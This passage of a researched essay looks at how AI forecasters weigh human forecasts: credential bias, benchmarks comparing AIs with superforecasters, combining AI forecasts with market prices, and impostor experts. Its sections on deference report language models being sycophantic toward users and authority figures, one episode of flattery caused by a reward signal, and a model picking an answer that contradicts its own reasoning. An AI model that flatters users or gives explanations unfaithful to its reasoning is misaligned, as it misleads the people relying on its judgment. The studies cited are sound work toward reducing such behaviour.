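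The closest test is probably a conversation-forecasting task in *BASIL* by Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025). Models read part of a conversation, such as a negotiation, and estimated the probability of a particular outcome. The researchers also asked them how likely some new evidence would be under each outcome, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much the evidence should change their estimates. In some prompts an unnamed person predicted the outcome, and in others the user did.

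Moving towards either prediction can be reasonable, because an opinion is evidence. But neither person claimed special knowledge, so Atwell and colleagues treated any extra movement towards the user's prediction as sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. They found sycophancy in several models and across three kinds of task. It made reasoning errors worse in models that already overreacted to evidence, but sometimes reduced them in models that underreacted.

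A model may rely less on titles if it has people's past forecasts. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) used a model to combine economists' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. When the researchers asked how it had set the weights for the last quarter of 1999, the model answered that it had reduced those of two economists who had made large errors in the previous quarter. Giving less weight to people who made large errors is sensible, but one quarter is very little evidence. A model's explanation also may not match how it reached its answer.

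*Human aversion?* (2025) measures how much weight a language model gives to predictions that the prompt attributes to people, machine-learning models or unidentified sources. Researchers could test whether credentials change that weight by replacing "human" with "professor" in some of the prompts.

### Why do models defer?

One possible cause is training on human approval. Companies often train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that OpenAI traced one episode of excessive flattery to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward had weakened another that was limiting the flattery.

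Approval can't be the whole explanation. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested how often models gave in when other AI models argued for a wrong answer. It compared finished chat models with their base versions, which are trained only to predict text. The base versions gave in at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. These were small models, and the pressure came from other AIs rather than human experts, so the result is only indirect evidence about credentials.

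Shapira and colleagues tested whether models defer to please the user who will read the answer. In some prompts they told the models that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's mistaken opinion had about the same effect either way. Training on approval could still have taught the models to defer even when the user won't see the answer.

Another likely cause is the text that models learn from. In textbooks and news reports, a physician who comments on a disease is usually right, so a model that learns to predict such text may also learn to associate titles with correct answers. This would explain why influence rose with rank although no prompt included an instruction to respect seniority. Deference might be a bigger problem in forecasting because articles often quote an expert's prediction when it is made, but far fewer later check whether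 it came true. No one has directly traced deference to particular training text.

### Attempts to reduce it

Mammen and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by editing activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. They wrote correct answers to about 90 questions in different styles, including a senior professional's and a beginner's. They then subtracted the average activations for the beginner's style from those for the senior style to get a direction associated with expertise. When they removed this direction while the models answered other questions, physicians' endorsements of wrong answers misled the models less. Adding it made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive.

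Two of the same researchers got a less encouraging result a few months later. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) calculated the difference in activations between prompts with a physician's endorsement and prompts with a first-year student's. Adding the average difference to the activations for prompts with lower-ranking endorsers had almost no effect. Adding the difference calculated for the specific question made the models much less accurate, as a physician's wrong endorsement did. This suggests that a title's effect on activations depends on the content of each question, which makes its influence hard to remove with one general edit.

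But in Kumar and Chopra's experiments, a general edit worked in four of five model families. It worked best in Qwen3.5, where agreement with a wrong source fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. In Gemma-4, agreement fell only from 58.7% to 55.8%. The studies calculated their edits differently, which may explain some of the difference in their results. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the edited models still benefited from correct sources.

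That omission matters because Shapira and colleagues found that methods for reducing deference to users also made models less responsive to good information. When they told models to resist users' mistaken opinions, the models also became less likely to follow credible sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. In each of two small models, they also deleted the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy. The edited models agreed less often with mistaken users, but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. An AI forecaster altered in this way might ignore both the professor's title and any new information she provides.

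Asking a model to reason step by step helps only partly. Joswin and colleagues describe a model that was asked about a diabetic patient's test results. It correctly worked out what each result should be, then chose the option a physician had endorsed, which contradicted its reasoning. An AI forecaster could similarly write a careful analysis of a war and then give a probability that doesn't follow from it.

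Atwell and colleagues trained models to change their probabilities by the amount Bayes' rule requires, given the models' own estimates of the evidence. This reduced sycophancy and errors in reasoning. The training lets a model keep learning from other people, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about how reliable they are. A model that wrongly assumes professors forecast wars well could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still give their predictions too much weight.

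Some of the most effective changes are to the prompt. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, one AI adviser who argued for the correct answer reduced the rate at which the model gave in by 54 to 73 percentage points. Adding a statement that all the advisers agreed raised the rate from 36% to 81%, although the arguments stayed the same. An AI that is combining a panel's forecasts should therefore see each one, including the outliers, instead of being told that the experts agree.

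Whoever writes the prompt can also leave out people's titles, or replace them with each person's measured accuracy if it is available. This doesn't help when users type their own titles into a chat, but a developer could have the AI make a forecast before it reads the user's message, then check how much the message changes the forecast and whether any new facts justify the change.

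## Do human forecasts still improve an AI's forecast?

An AI that makes its own forecast before reading the user's message must then reconcile it with the user's forecast. When AI forecasters were much worse than skilled people, moving towards the user's number was usually wise. The best AIs now forecast about as well as the best people, so an AI should move only if the user's forecast contains something its own lacks.

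### How close are the best AIs to the best people?

ForecastBench includes "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market questions", which come from public forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions.

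"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute calculated that if an AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one it saw would arise by chance 41% of the time for Cassi's system and 14% to 16% of the time for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference.

Metaculus runs a second comparison, FutureEval, with new questions each season. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") competes with a team of the ten best AI bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

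| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer 2026 contest, the Pros led by only 0.26 points a question. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time. The Pros did somewhat better as individuals, with four of the ten beating every bot, down from nine of ten in the spring.

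People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026, bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer edition. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success, but the leaderboard is public.

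### An old baseline and a visible market price

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024 and haven't taken part since. The institute estimates how they would compare on later questions by adjusting for difficulty, and it acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little opportunity to update their forecasts, although they normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that AIs have caught up, but these facts about the baseline are not in dispute. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

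Good Judgment also cited the Pros' large lead in Metaculus's contests as evidence that people were still ahead. The 2026 seasons have since nearly erased that lead.

Its other main objection is that AIs may be copying market prices. Many systems on ForecastBench are given a recent market price with each market question, and an earlier analysis found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A system could get a respectable score by repeating the price with small changes, but its forecast, however accurate, would be useless to anyone who already had the price.

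Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that, in August 2026, a forecaster who submitted every market price exactly as shown would have had a Brier Index of about 70.9% on market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5% without the market price and 68.1% with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

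Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above the copying line, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it. Copying alone therefore can't explain the best AI's result. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Dominus also ran a stricter test, comparing 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the prompts. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than that price. None was reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

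*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group, bases its title claim on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It also finds that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as the AIs. That comparison relies on a single round of human forecasts, so the same doubts about the 2024 baseline apply.

The *Financial Times* compared an AI, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters were more confident than either in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one event that everyone already thought very likely is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

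### Can a less accurate person still help?

Mathematically, a worse forecaster's predictions can improve a better one's if their errors differ. A head-to-head contest doesn't measure that improvement. Even if the Pros had lost to the bots by a wide margin, adding their forecasts might still have made the bots' forecasts better.

There is a direct test, which needs a set of past questions on which both the AI and the person made forecasts. It uses the earlier formula for two sources, g + λ(f − g), where g is now the AI's forecast and f is the person's. If y is the outcome (1 or 0), the λ that gives the best average Brier score on those questions is

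λ = Σ(y − g)(f − g) / Σ(f − g)²

λ is the slope from a regression of the AI's errors on the person's disagreements with it. If λ is about zero, the disagreements don't predict which way the AI will be wrong, and the AI should ignore them. A λ above zero means the person has information that the AI's forecast is missing.

Suppose an AI gives each of 20 local truces a 50% chance of lasting a month. A specialist says 80% for ten of them and 20% for the rest. Six of the first ten last, as do four of the other ten. The specialist's average Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than the AI's 0.25. But the formula gives the specialist a weight of λ = 1/3, so the best combined forecasts are 60% and 40%, and these score 0.24. The specialist can tell stronger truces from weaker ones but greatly exaggerates the difference.

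Twenty questions are too few to trust this result. The standard error of λ is about 0.37, larger than λ itself, so the specialist's apparent contribution could easily be luck. With about 100 similar questions, λ would be twice its standard error. The two forecasts should also be made on the same day, since otherwise the later one may look informative only because it includes more news. The person also shouldn't have seen the AI's forecast, because they might repeat it instead of adding what they know independently.

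In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) applied a similar regression to 15 language models. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' (a correlation of 0.48), and the weights were almost unrelated to each model's own accuracy (−0.08). On 94 new questions, the weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average. The models had no access to search and forecast badly, so even the better score barely beats a constant forecast of 50%. But there is no obvious reason why giving more weight to forecasters with different errors should help only when the forecasters are machines.

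### AI forecasts combined with market prices

Market prices are the easiest human forecasts to test because there are so many of them. In November 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the regression on forecasts by their AIA Forecaster, with the weights restricted to positive numbers that add up to 1. They used 322 busy markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts on five dates for each. The last column gives the Brier score on questions that the regression hadn't seen:

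| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Weight on the AI | Weight on the market | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.106 |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.079 |

On the busy markets, a combination of the AI's forecast and the human traders' price was more accurate than either alone. The best combination gave the AI about a third of the weight, even though the AI was less accurate than the price. Adding the traders' price improved the AI's score by 0.020.

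On the ForecastBench questions, adding the market price made the AI's forecasts slightly worse, but the AI had apparently already used that price. Its score of 0.075 matches the one Alur and colleagues report for a version of the system that had seen the price. Without the price, the system scored 0.085. The traders' forecasts therefore seem to have helped the AI, and adding them again in the regression gave no further improvement. The regression weights are also very uncertain because there were only 76 questions.

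Most of these tests used past events, so the AI's searches may have turned up the answers. Alur and colleagues estimated that this affected about 1.65% of search results and found that removing suspect forecasts barely changed the scores. But Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, repeated searches after events had finished, asking the search engines only for older pages. One search engine's results still all but gave away the answers to 92% of the questions. A model that read those results got a Brier score of 0.080, compared with 0.224 when it read search results saved before the events.

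Tao and colleagues avoided the problem by saving search results for 150 open questions every two days in September 2026 and giving them to the models later. The best of the four models they ranked had a Brier score of 0.217 just before the events, compared with 0.176 for the market. Even a combination weighted heavily towards the market did worse than the market alone.

The two studies had different results on whether an AI can improve on a market price that is more accurate than its own forecast. This could be because the AIA Forecaster averages many attempts and chooses its own searches, whereas Tao and colleagues' models each read a fixed set of search results. Leaked answers may also have inflated the AIA Forecaster's measured accuracy. On 64 markets that were still open when it made its forecasts, it scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but that sample is too small to show which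 is more accurate.

### An investor who made the AI worse

A single expert has much less to add than a market price, which combines many people's knowledge. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found this in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, using 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs read the same summaries and judged which project in each pair would raise more. The researchers turned these choices into rankings and compared them with the sums the projects eventually raised.

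| Who ranked the projects | Correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Managers as a group | 0.19 |
| Least accurate investor | 0.04 |

The best model's forecasts got worse when the best investor's were added. Adding another strong model's forecasts raised the correlation from 0.74 to 0.77, though a gain that small could be chance.

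The combination failed largely because it gave the investor too much influence. If it was roughly an average of the two rankings, the figures imply that the rankings had a correlation of about 0.58. The best weight for the investor's ranking would then have been only a few per cent, and the improvement too small to notice. If an AI could only weight the two rankings equally or ignore the investor's, it should have ignored the investor's. It also couldn't have identified the best investor by credentials, because the least accurate one had an MBA and investment experience too.

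The design gave people little chance to contribute because everyone read the same standard summary. An investor who knew the founders or had tried the product couldn't use that knowledge. The study shows that these people interpreted shared information worse than the model did, but it didn't test what they would have added with information of their own.

The managers were also better at picking the top projects than their low correlation suggests. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. Someone who wants to fund a few winners might therefore prefer the managers' ranking, although the investor ordered the whole list better.

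### Showing the AI what people think

A developer can put the human forecast in the model's prompt instead of averaging the two forecasts. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd. Both models became more accurate, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found no measurable benefit from showing models human forecasts. They gave models news about Metaculus questions and checked whether the models changed their forecasts as the site's users had. In one version, the prompt also included the users' forecast. Copying it should have helped a great deal, because the models' score depended on how closely they followed the users. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and much larger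 ones may do better.

A newer model made better use of a human forecast but still gave it too little weight. Tao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.8 Flash market prices while it traded on its forecasts. On average, it moved its forecasts about halfway towards the market price, which improved its Brier score by 0.018. Adopting the price outright would have improved the score by another 0.010. Language models can therefore defer too little to a market that is more accurate than they are, even though the experiments on authority bias showed that they can defer too much to a professor.

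Models can also help combine human forecasts. In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, a model's combination of economists' forecasts for the euro area was more accurate than a plain average one year ahead. Two years ahead, the advantage was smaller and often indistinguishable from chance, perhaps because the economists' forecasts were poor that far ahead.

Letting people make the final forecast can work too. In the earlier experiment with 991 people, even the assistant built to be overconfident made their forecasts more accurate, according to Xu and colleagues. But the experiment didn't test whether the people forecast better than a strong AI would have alone, which someone deciding whether to keep a person involved needs to know.

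### What people can still supply

Tao and colleagues' study offers the best clues about what AI forecasters lack. They took 111 cases in which the models had done much worse than the market, gave the outcomes to one of those models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and asked it to identify the fact that would have helped. Missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. In one case, the question was whether an album would sell more than 50,000 copies in its first week. Every search engine returned projections of at most 46,000, but the market's forecast was 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Some traders had probably seen sales or streaming figures that the searches didn't find.

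Most of the missing facts had either turned up in a different search engine or never been searched for. A person can point the AI to such a fact, but better searching would also find it, so this advantage may not last. People who know things that aren't online are harder to replace. An aid worker may have noticed that soldiers at a checkpoint have stopped wearing helmets, or a mediator may know that one delegation has booked its flights home.

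The AI gains more from such facts than from the accompanying forecast. If the ceasefire specialist says that a local commander told her yesterday to expect a truce, the AI can ask how often the commander has been right and judge for itself how much weight to give the news.

People may also be better than AI at judging unusual events, though the evidence is thin. Good Judgment's example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when markets shifted towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment chose that example itself, and it shows people beating a market, not an AI. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that ForecastBench's market questions already test judgment about new, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that many don't, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano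 Ronaldo at the World Cup. According to Dominus, half of the market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so their answers are rarely surprising.

In Metaculus's spring contest, the bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but better on numerical ones. This is weak evidence that people still have an advantage on some kinds of question. The contest had only 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus warns against reading much into the difference.

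Csaszar and colleagues suggest that in settings like theirs, people may contribute most before and after the forecast, by choosing the question, gathering the information and acting on the answer. The aid agency's specialist might contribute most by pointing out that a ceasefire won't help if the road to the border stays mined, and that the AI should instead forecast when the road will open.

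## Where does weighting by credentials backfire?

If a specialist warns an AI that a road is mined, the warning would be just as useful coming from a truck driver. But if the AI gives her predictions extra weight because of her title, other people have a reason to claim the same title.

### Anyone can claim expertise

Suppose 100 people send forecasts to an AI, and 20 of them are experts who say so. If a quarter of the other 80 also claim to be experts, the AI receives 40 claims of expertise, and half of them are false, even though most of the non-experts were honest.

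The claims still carry some information, but much less than a proven credential would. Let the experts' typical error again be 1 and the laypeople's 1.5, with no overlap between their errors. The last column gives the weight that a self-described expert deserves, compared with someone who is definitely a layperson:

| Non-experts who claim expertise | Claims that are true | Weight a claimant deserves |
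|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.25 |
| 10% | 71% | 1.66 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.38 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.16 |

The share of false claims to expertise will probably grow once people learn that such claims bring influence or money. An AI might measure the accuracy of self-described experts, find that they deserve extra weight, and announce that they will get it. The announcement would attract impostors, who would lower the group's average accuracy and soon make the weight too high.

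Something like this has happened to expert networks, companies that arrange paid conversations between investors and specialists. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reports that investors' demand for people who understand AI has attracted impostors. The networks have responded with extra screening, identity checks and questions designed to expose AI avatars.

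One person with many accounts can do more damage than many separate impostors. Suppose one of the 20 false claimants opens another 20 accounts and sends the same forecast from each. The AI now has 60 self-described experts, a third of them real. But 21 of the 60 forecasts contain the same person's error, so averaging can't cancel it. The squared error of the claimants' average rises from 0.04 to 0.29, even if the impostor is trying to be accurate.

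Inventing people has also become easy. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an agency that pitched stories to journalists using publicists who didn't exist. An AI that collects expert opinion from the web may find invented experts there too. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) reports that one such expert was widely quoted on psychology. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that a single news site had quoted five nonexistent employees of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, within two months.

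Checking claims of expertise helps, but less when experts are rare. In the original group of 100, a check that passes every expert and catches 90% of impostors raises the share of true claims from 50% to 91%. On a public website where 2% of users are experts and a quarter of the rest claim to be, the same check raises the share from 7.5% to 45%.

Editors who commission freelance journalists face the same problem. Looi (2026) writes in *The age of impersonators and AI* that the journal *Science* now requires a video call with every journalist, after it published work by an impersonator. Such a call confirms a person's identity but doesn't make a doctorate a better guide to forecasting accuracy.

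A true claim can also mislead. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, gives the example of a lecturer who became famous online for predicting the American war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Mouynes accepts that the prediction was real but says the lecturer has made hundreds, most of them wrong or still unresolved. Checking the famous prediction would confirm the claim but reveal almost nothing about the lecturer's accuracy.

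Unverified claims of expertise were still informative in the British COVID-19 survey and among Tetlock's nuclear experts. But neither group gained influence by claiming expertise, so their honesty doesn't show whether people would be honest if an AI gave more weight to predictions from self-described experts.

### Forecasts that serve a reputation

Genuine professionals may have reasons to publish something other than their best estimate. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models two such reasons, which distort forecasts in opposite directions.

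Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year. An economist's private research points to 4%, and she considers the research and the common view equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume she is honest can infer from her forecast that her research pointed to 4%. Next year they will judge her talent by how close that 4% was to actual growth.

She expects growth of 3%, so she would look most talented if clients thought her research had pointed to exactly 3%. Someone whose research had pointed to 3% would honestly forecast 2.5%, so she publishes 2.5%. She has moved her forecast towards the consensus out of concern for her reputation.

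Sensible clients will eventually expect this and stop taking her exact numbers at face value. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that in the resulting equilibrium she can credibly convey whether her research pointed above or below the consensus, but not how far. Clients therefore learn less from her forecasts than they would if she weren't trying to look well informed.

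A contest with one winner has the opposite effect. If growth turns out to be 2%, many economists will have predicted it and will share the credit. If it turns out to be 4%, someone who predicted that figure may get all the attention. The economist therefore gains by publishing a number above the 3% she actually expects, even though it is less likely to be right.

Marinovic and colleagues used economists' growth forecasts, published in *Business Week* for 1972 to 2004, to estimate which effect is stronger. Their model implies the economists should have given their private information about 13% of the weight, but they gave it about 27%. This fits the contest theory, though overconfidence would produce the same pattern. The estimate may also be too high, because the model assumes all the economists started with the same view of the economy.

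If the figures are right, an AI can undo much of the distortion without knowing its cause. For example, when the consensus was 2% growth and an economist predicts 4%, the AI should move only about halfway from the consensus to the economist's number, to 3%. This works only if the economist exaggerates by a predictable amount.

Exaggeration makes weighting by credentials more of a problem if senior people exaggerate more. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists in the *Business Week* survey made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. For each additional decade of experience, their growth forecasts moved 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). The increase was concentrated among 11 people who had founded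 consulting firms named after themselves. Lamont attributed this to owners needing publicity more than employees do.

Other surveys only partly confirm Lamont's findings. Stark's *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which used a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, contradicted his results. Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (2004) also found no effect of age in the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel. But independent forecasters on that panel made more extreme predictions than those employed by financial institutions, which supports Lamont's point about publicity. An AI has more reason to be cautious about an economist who owns a consultancy than about one who is simply older.

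Anonymity may not solve the problem, even though nobody wins publicity with an unnamed forecast. The Philadelphia survey identifies its members only by code numbers, yet Marinovic and colleagues found that its forecasts were even more spread out than the public ones in *Business Week*. People in the industry had told the researchers that forecasters often send anonymous surveys the numbers they have already prepared for publication.

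In a laboratory study, *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani asked participants to make reports that others would use to judge how well informed the participants were. They reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but some of the results didn't fit it.

Forecasters can also protect their reputations by making predictions too vague to score. Mouynes graded 135 annual outlooks from 15 institutions, including Morgan Stanley and the International Monetary Fund, and found that 16% named the event that went on to move markets. That is a severe test, and Mouynes runs a firm that sells its own geopolitical advice. But Mouynes also complains that such outlooks contain no probabilities or deadlines, and an AI can easily check that. An AI can't turn a statement like "trade tensions are a risk" into a forecast, however famous the institution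 that made it.

### Experts with a stake in the answer

The more closely a person's job title matches the question, the more likely that person is to have a stake in the answer. The people who know most about a company's next product, for example, usually work for the company. A manager who says that a new drone will ship by June has seen the test results and the factory schedule, but may also want to reassure investors, discourage a rival or please a boss.

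Hong and Kubik found that brokerage houses reward this kind of bias in the analysts who forecast companies' earnings. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to better jobs, but among equally accurate analysts, the optimistic ones did better. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when an analyst's employer had helped the company sell its shares.

Knowledge may even make the bias worse. When Marinovic and colleagues extend their model to forecasters who gain from being optimistic, those with more precise information are more biased. They also cite contrary evidence, including studies in which bias fell when analysts had a personal reputation to lose or faced more competitors. An AI therefore can't assume that the best-informed insider is the most or the least biased. People can also be too optimistic without any financial stake, as the climate experts may have been about hydrogen and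 carbon capture.

A conflict of interest is a reason to interpret a forecast differently, but not to ignore it. Suppose company staff predict an on-time launch for 95% of the products that ship on time and for 70% of those that don't. If an AI starts with a 50% estimate that a product will ship on time, it should raise that estimate only to 58% when an employee predicts success. If the employee predicts a delay, the AI should lower its estimate to 14%, because staff rarely predict delays for products that ship on time. An AI that ignored employees would lose these predictions of delay, which are more informative than their predictions of success.

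### Labels that make arguments look better

A person's title can also change how good their reasons seem. The closest evidence comes from research on secrecy. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how Americans judge foreign policy information. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

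Another experiment used two real government papers from 1995 on whether the United States should try to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper favoured intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it. The researchers told participants that one paper, chosen at random, had been classified and that the other had always been public. According to Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, most people thought whichever paper was labelled classified was more accurate and better reasoned.

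If an AI reacts to titles in the same way, weighting by credentials will count them twice. Suppose it puts the chance of a ceasefire at 30%, then reads an argument that ought to double the odds, raising the forecast to 46%. If the words "regional specialist" make the argument seem strong enough to triple the odds, the forecast rises to 56%. The aid agency now moves its supplies, even though the AI hasn't yet applied any extra weight for the title. The participants in these experiments were people, and "secret" isn't a credential, but other tests have found that a physician's endorsement can greatly change language models' answers.

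Secrecy and titles can be reliable signs of quality. American intelligence agencies warned about the invasion of Ukraine before public forecasters took it seriously, so a reader who trusts classified reports more isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the experiment, though, the label was random, and participants could read the full text. When an AI can read the whole argument, a label should add little to its judgment of the reasoning, though it is more useful when the argument depends on facts the AI can't check. McIntosh (2026), in *Invisible Trust Markers*, warns that people also fake classification stamps and credentials because readers trust them without thinking.

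### Experts who have read the AI's forecast

Experts increasingly consult AI before they make forecasts. If an AI then treats their forecasts as independent evidence, it may be counting its own output twice.

Suppose an AI publishes a 70% chance of a ceasefire. Three specialists with no information of their own would have said 50%, but they read the AI's forecast, move to 60%, and send that number to the AI. If the AI assumes that each specialist started at 50% and found new evidence, it multiplies its odds by 1.5 three times. Its forecast rises from 70% to 89%, although nobody has learned anything about the war. Giving the specialists extra weight for their credentials would raise it further.

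Averaging causes a different error when the specialists have already seen the AI's forecast, because it counts the AI's evidence more than once. Suppose the AI's evidence points to 30% and four specialists each reach 60% through independent research. If all five forecasts are equally good, their average of 54% is a sensible answer. But if the specialists first read the AI's 30% and each move halfway towards it, they say 45% and the average is 42%. The AI's evidence now has 60% of the weight instead of 20%. The specialists also seem to agree with the AI much more than they do, which could make everyone too confident.

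Consulting several AIs may not restore much independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates the problem because Spiro measured errors against the final outcome, which is either 0 or 1. By that measure, two people who independently answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors. But all three models also gave events too high a probability on average.

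Spiro then looked for signs that AI had influenced people's forecasts. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd later moved slightly towards the answers the models would give. Once Spiro accounted for the crowd's movement towards the truth, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. It also measured the change only up to early 2023, when few forecasters can have been relying on AI, so it doesn't show how much they rely on it now.

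Experts may also forecast better after reading an AI's forecast, as the participants in the experiment with 991 people did. Hiding the AI's forecast from them would avoid double-counting but could make each expert less accurate. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) mathematically models a similar choice, in which forecasters may hear a colleague's opinion before they revise. In the model, telling some forecasters that a colleague agrees can improve decisions, partly because those who hear nothing take contrary evidence more seriously. But if missing an event is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the decision-maker prefers not to share opinions among forecasters. An aid agency that fears being caught without supplies might be in that position.

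The reasons people give for their forecasts can reveal some of the overlap. If a specialist writes "I was at 50% until I saw your forecast," the AI should not count her number. If she instead describes a conversation with a local commander, she has given the AI new information. *Tell Me Why* (2025) studies how to reward people for such explanations and compares their value with that of combining the forecasts alone.

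### People without a credential

Weighting by credentials can backfire when someone with useful information has no title that an AI would recognise. Suppose ten professors put the chance that a truce will hold at 30%, while a dispatcher whose trucks cross the front line puts it at 80% because soldiers have stopped searching them. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 35%. If each professor counts three times as much as the dispatcher, it is 32%.

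The difference is small because one person in eleven has little influence either way. The AI loses much more if it invites only people with credentials or doesn't read the reasons of people with low weights, because then it never learns about the searches. The remaining panelists may also make more of the same errors.

This kind of exclusion can also perpetuate itself. An AI that never asks dispatchers for forecasts never scores any, so it has no record that could show they deserve more weight. Meanwhile, the professors build up records on hundreds of questions, so a later version of the AI that relied only on track records would still favour them.

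Little direct evidence shows how much this reduces accuracy. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention a 1995 report in *The Economist* that a group of London dustmen had done surprisingly well at forecasting the economy. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that the dustmen had no professional reputation to protect. But a few good forecasts by a small group could be luck. And because collecting rubbish gives people no obvious inside knowledge of the economy, the story is better evidence against relying on economists' titles than for the value of practical experience.

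Ignoring credentials also has drawbacks, especially in jobs where forecasters quickly learn whether they were right. Suppose a meteorologist gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and 19 neighbours guess 30%. A plain average is 33%, but anyone planning a wedding that day should believe the meteorologist. The neighbours might catch up if an AI scored everyone's forecasts for a year, but those scores would come too late to help with tomorrow's forecast.

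Equal weighting also fails when most people share a misconception. In the British COVID-19 survey, the public's median estimate of the fatality rate was more than three times too high, while the experts' was fairly close. Members of the public outnumbered the experts by about 15 to 1, so a median that counted everyone equally would have been close to the public's estimate. Recruiting more members of the public wouldn't have helped, because most of them overestimated the rate.

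## How should an AI forecaster set the weights?

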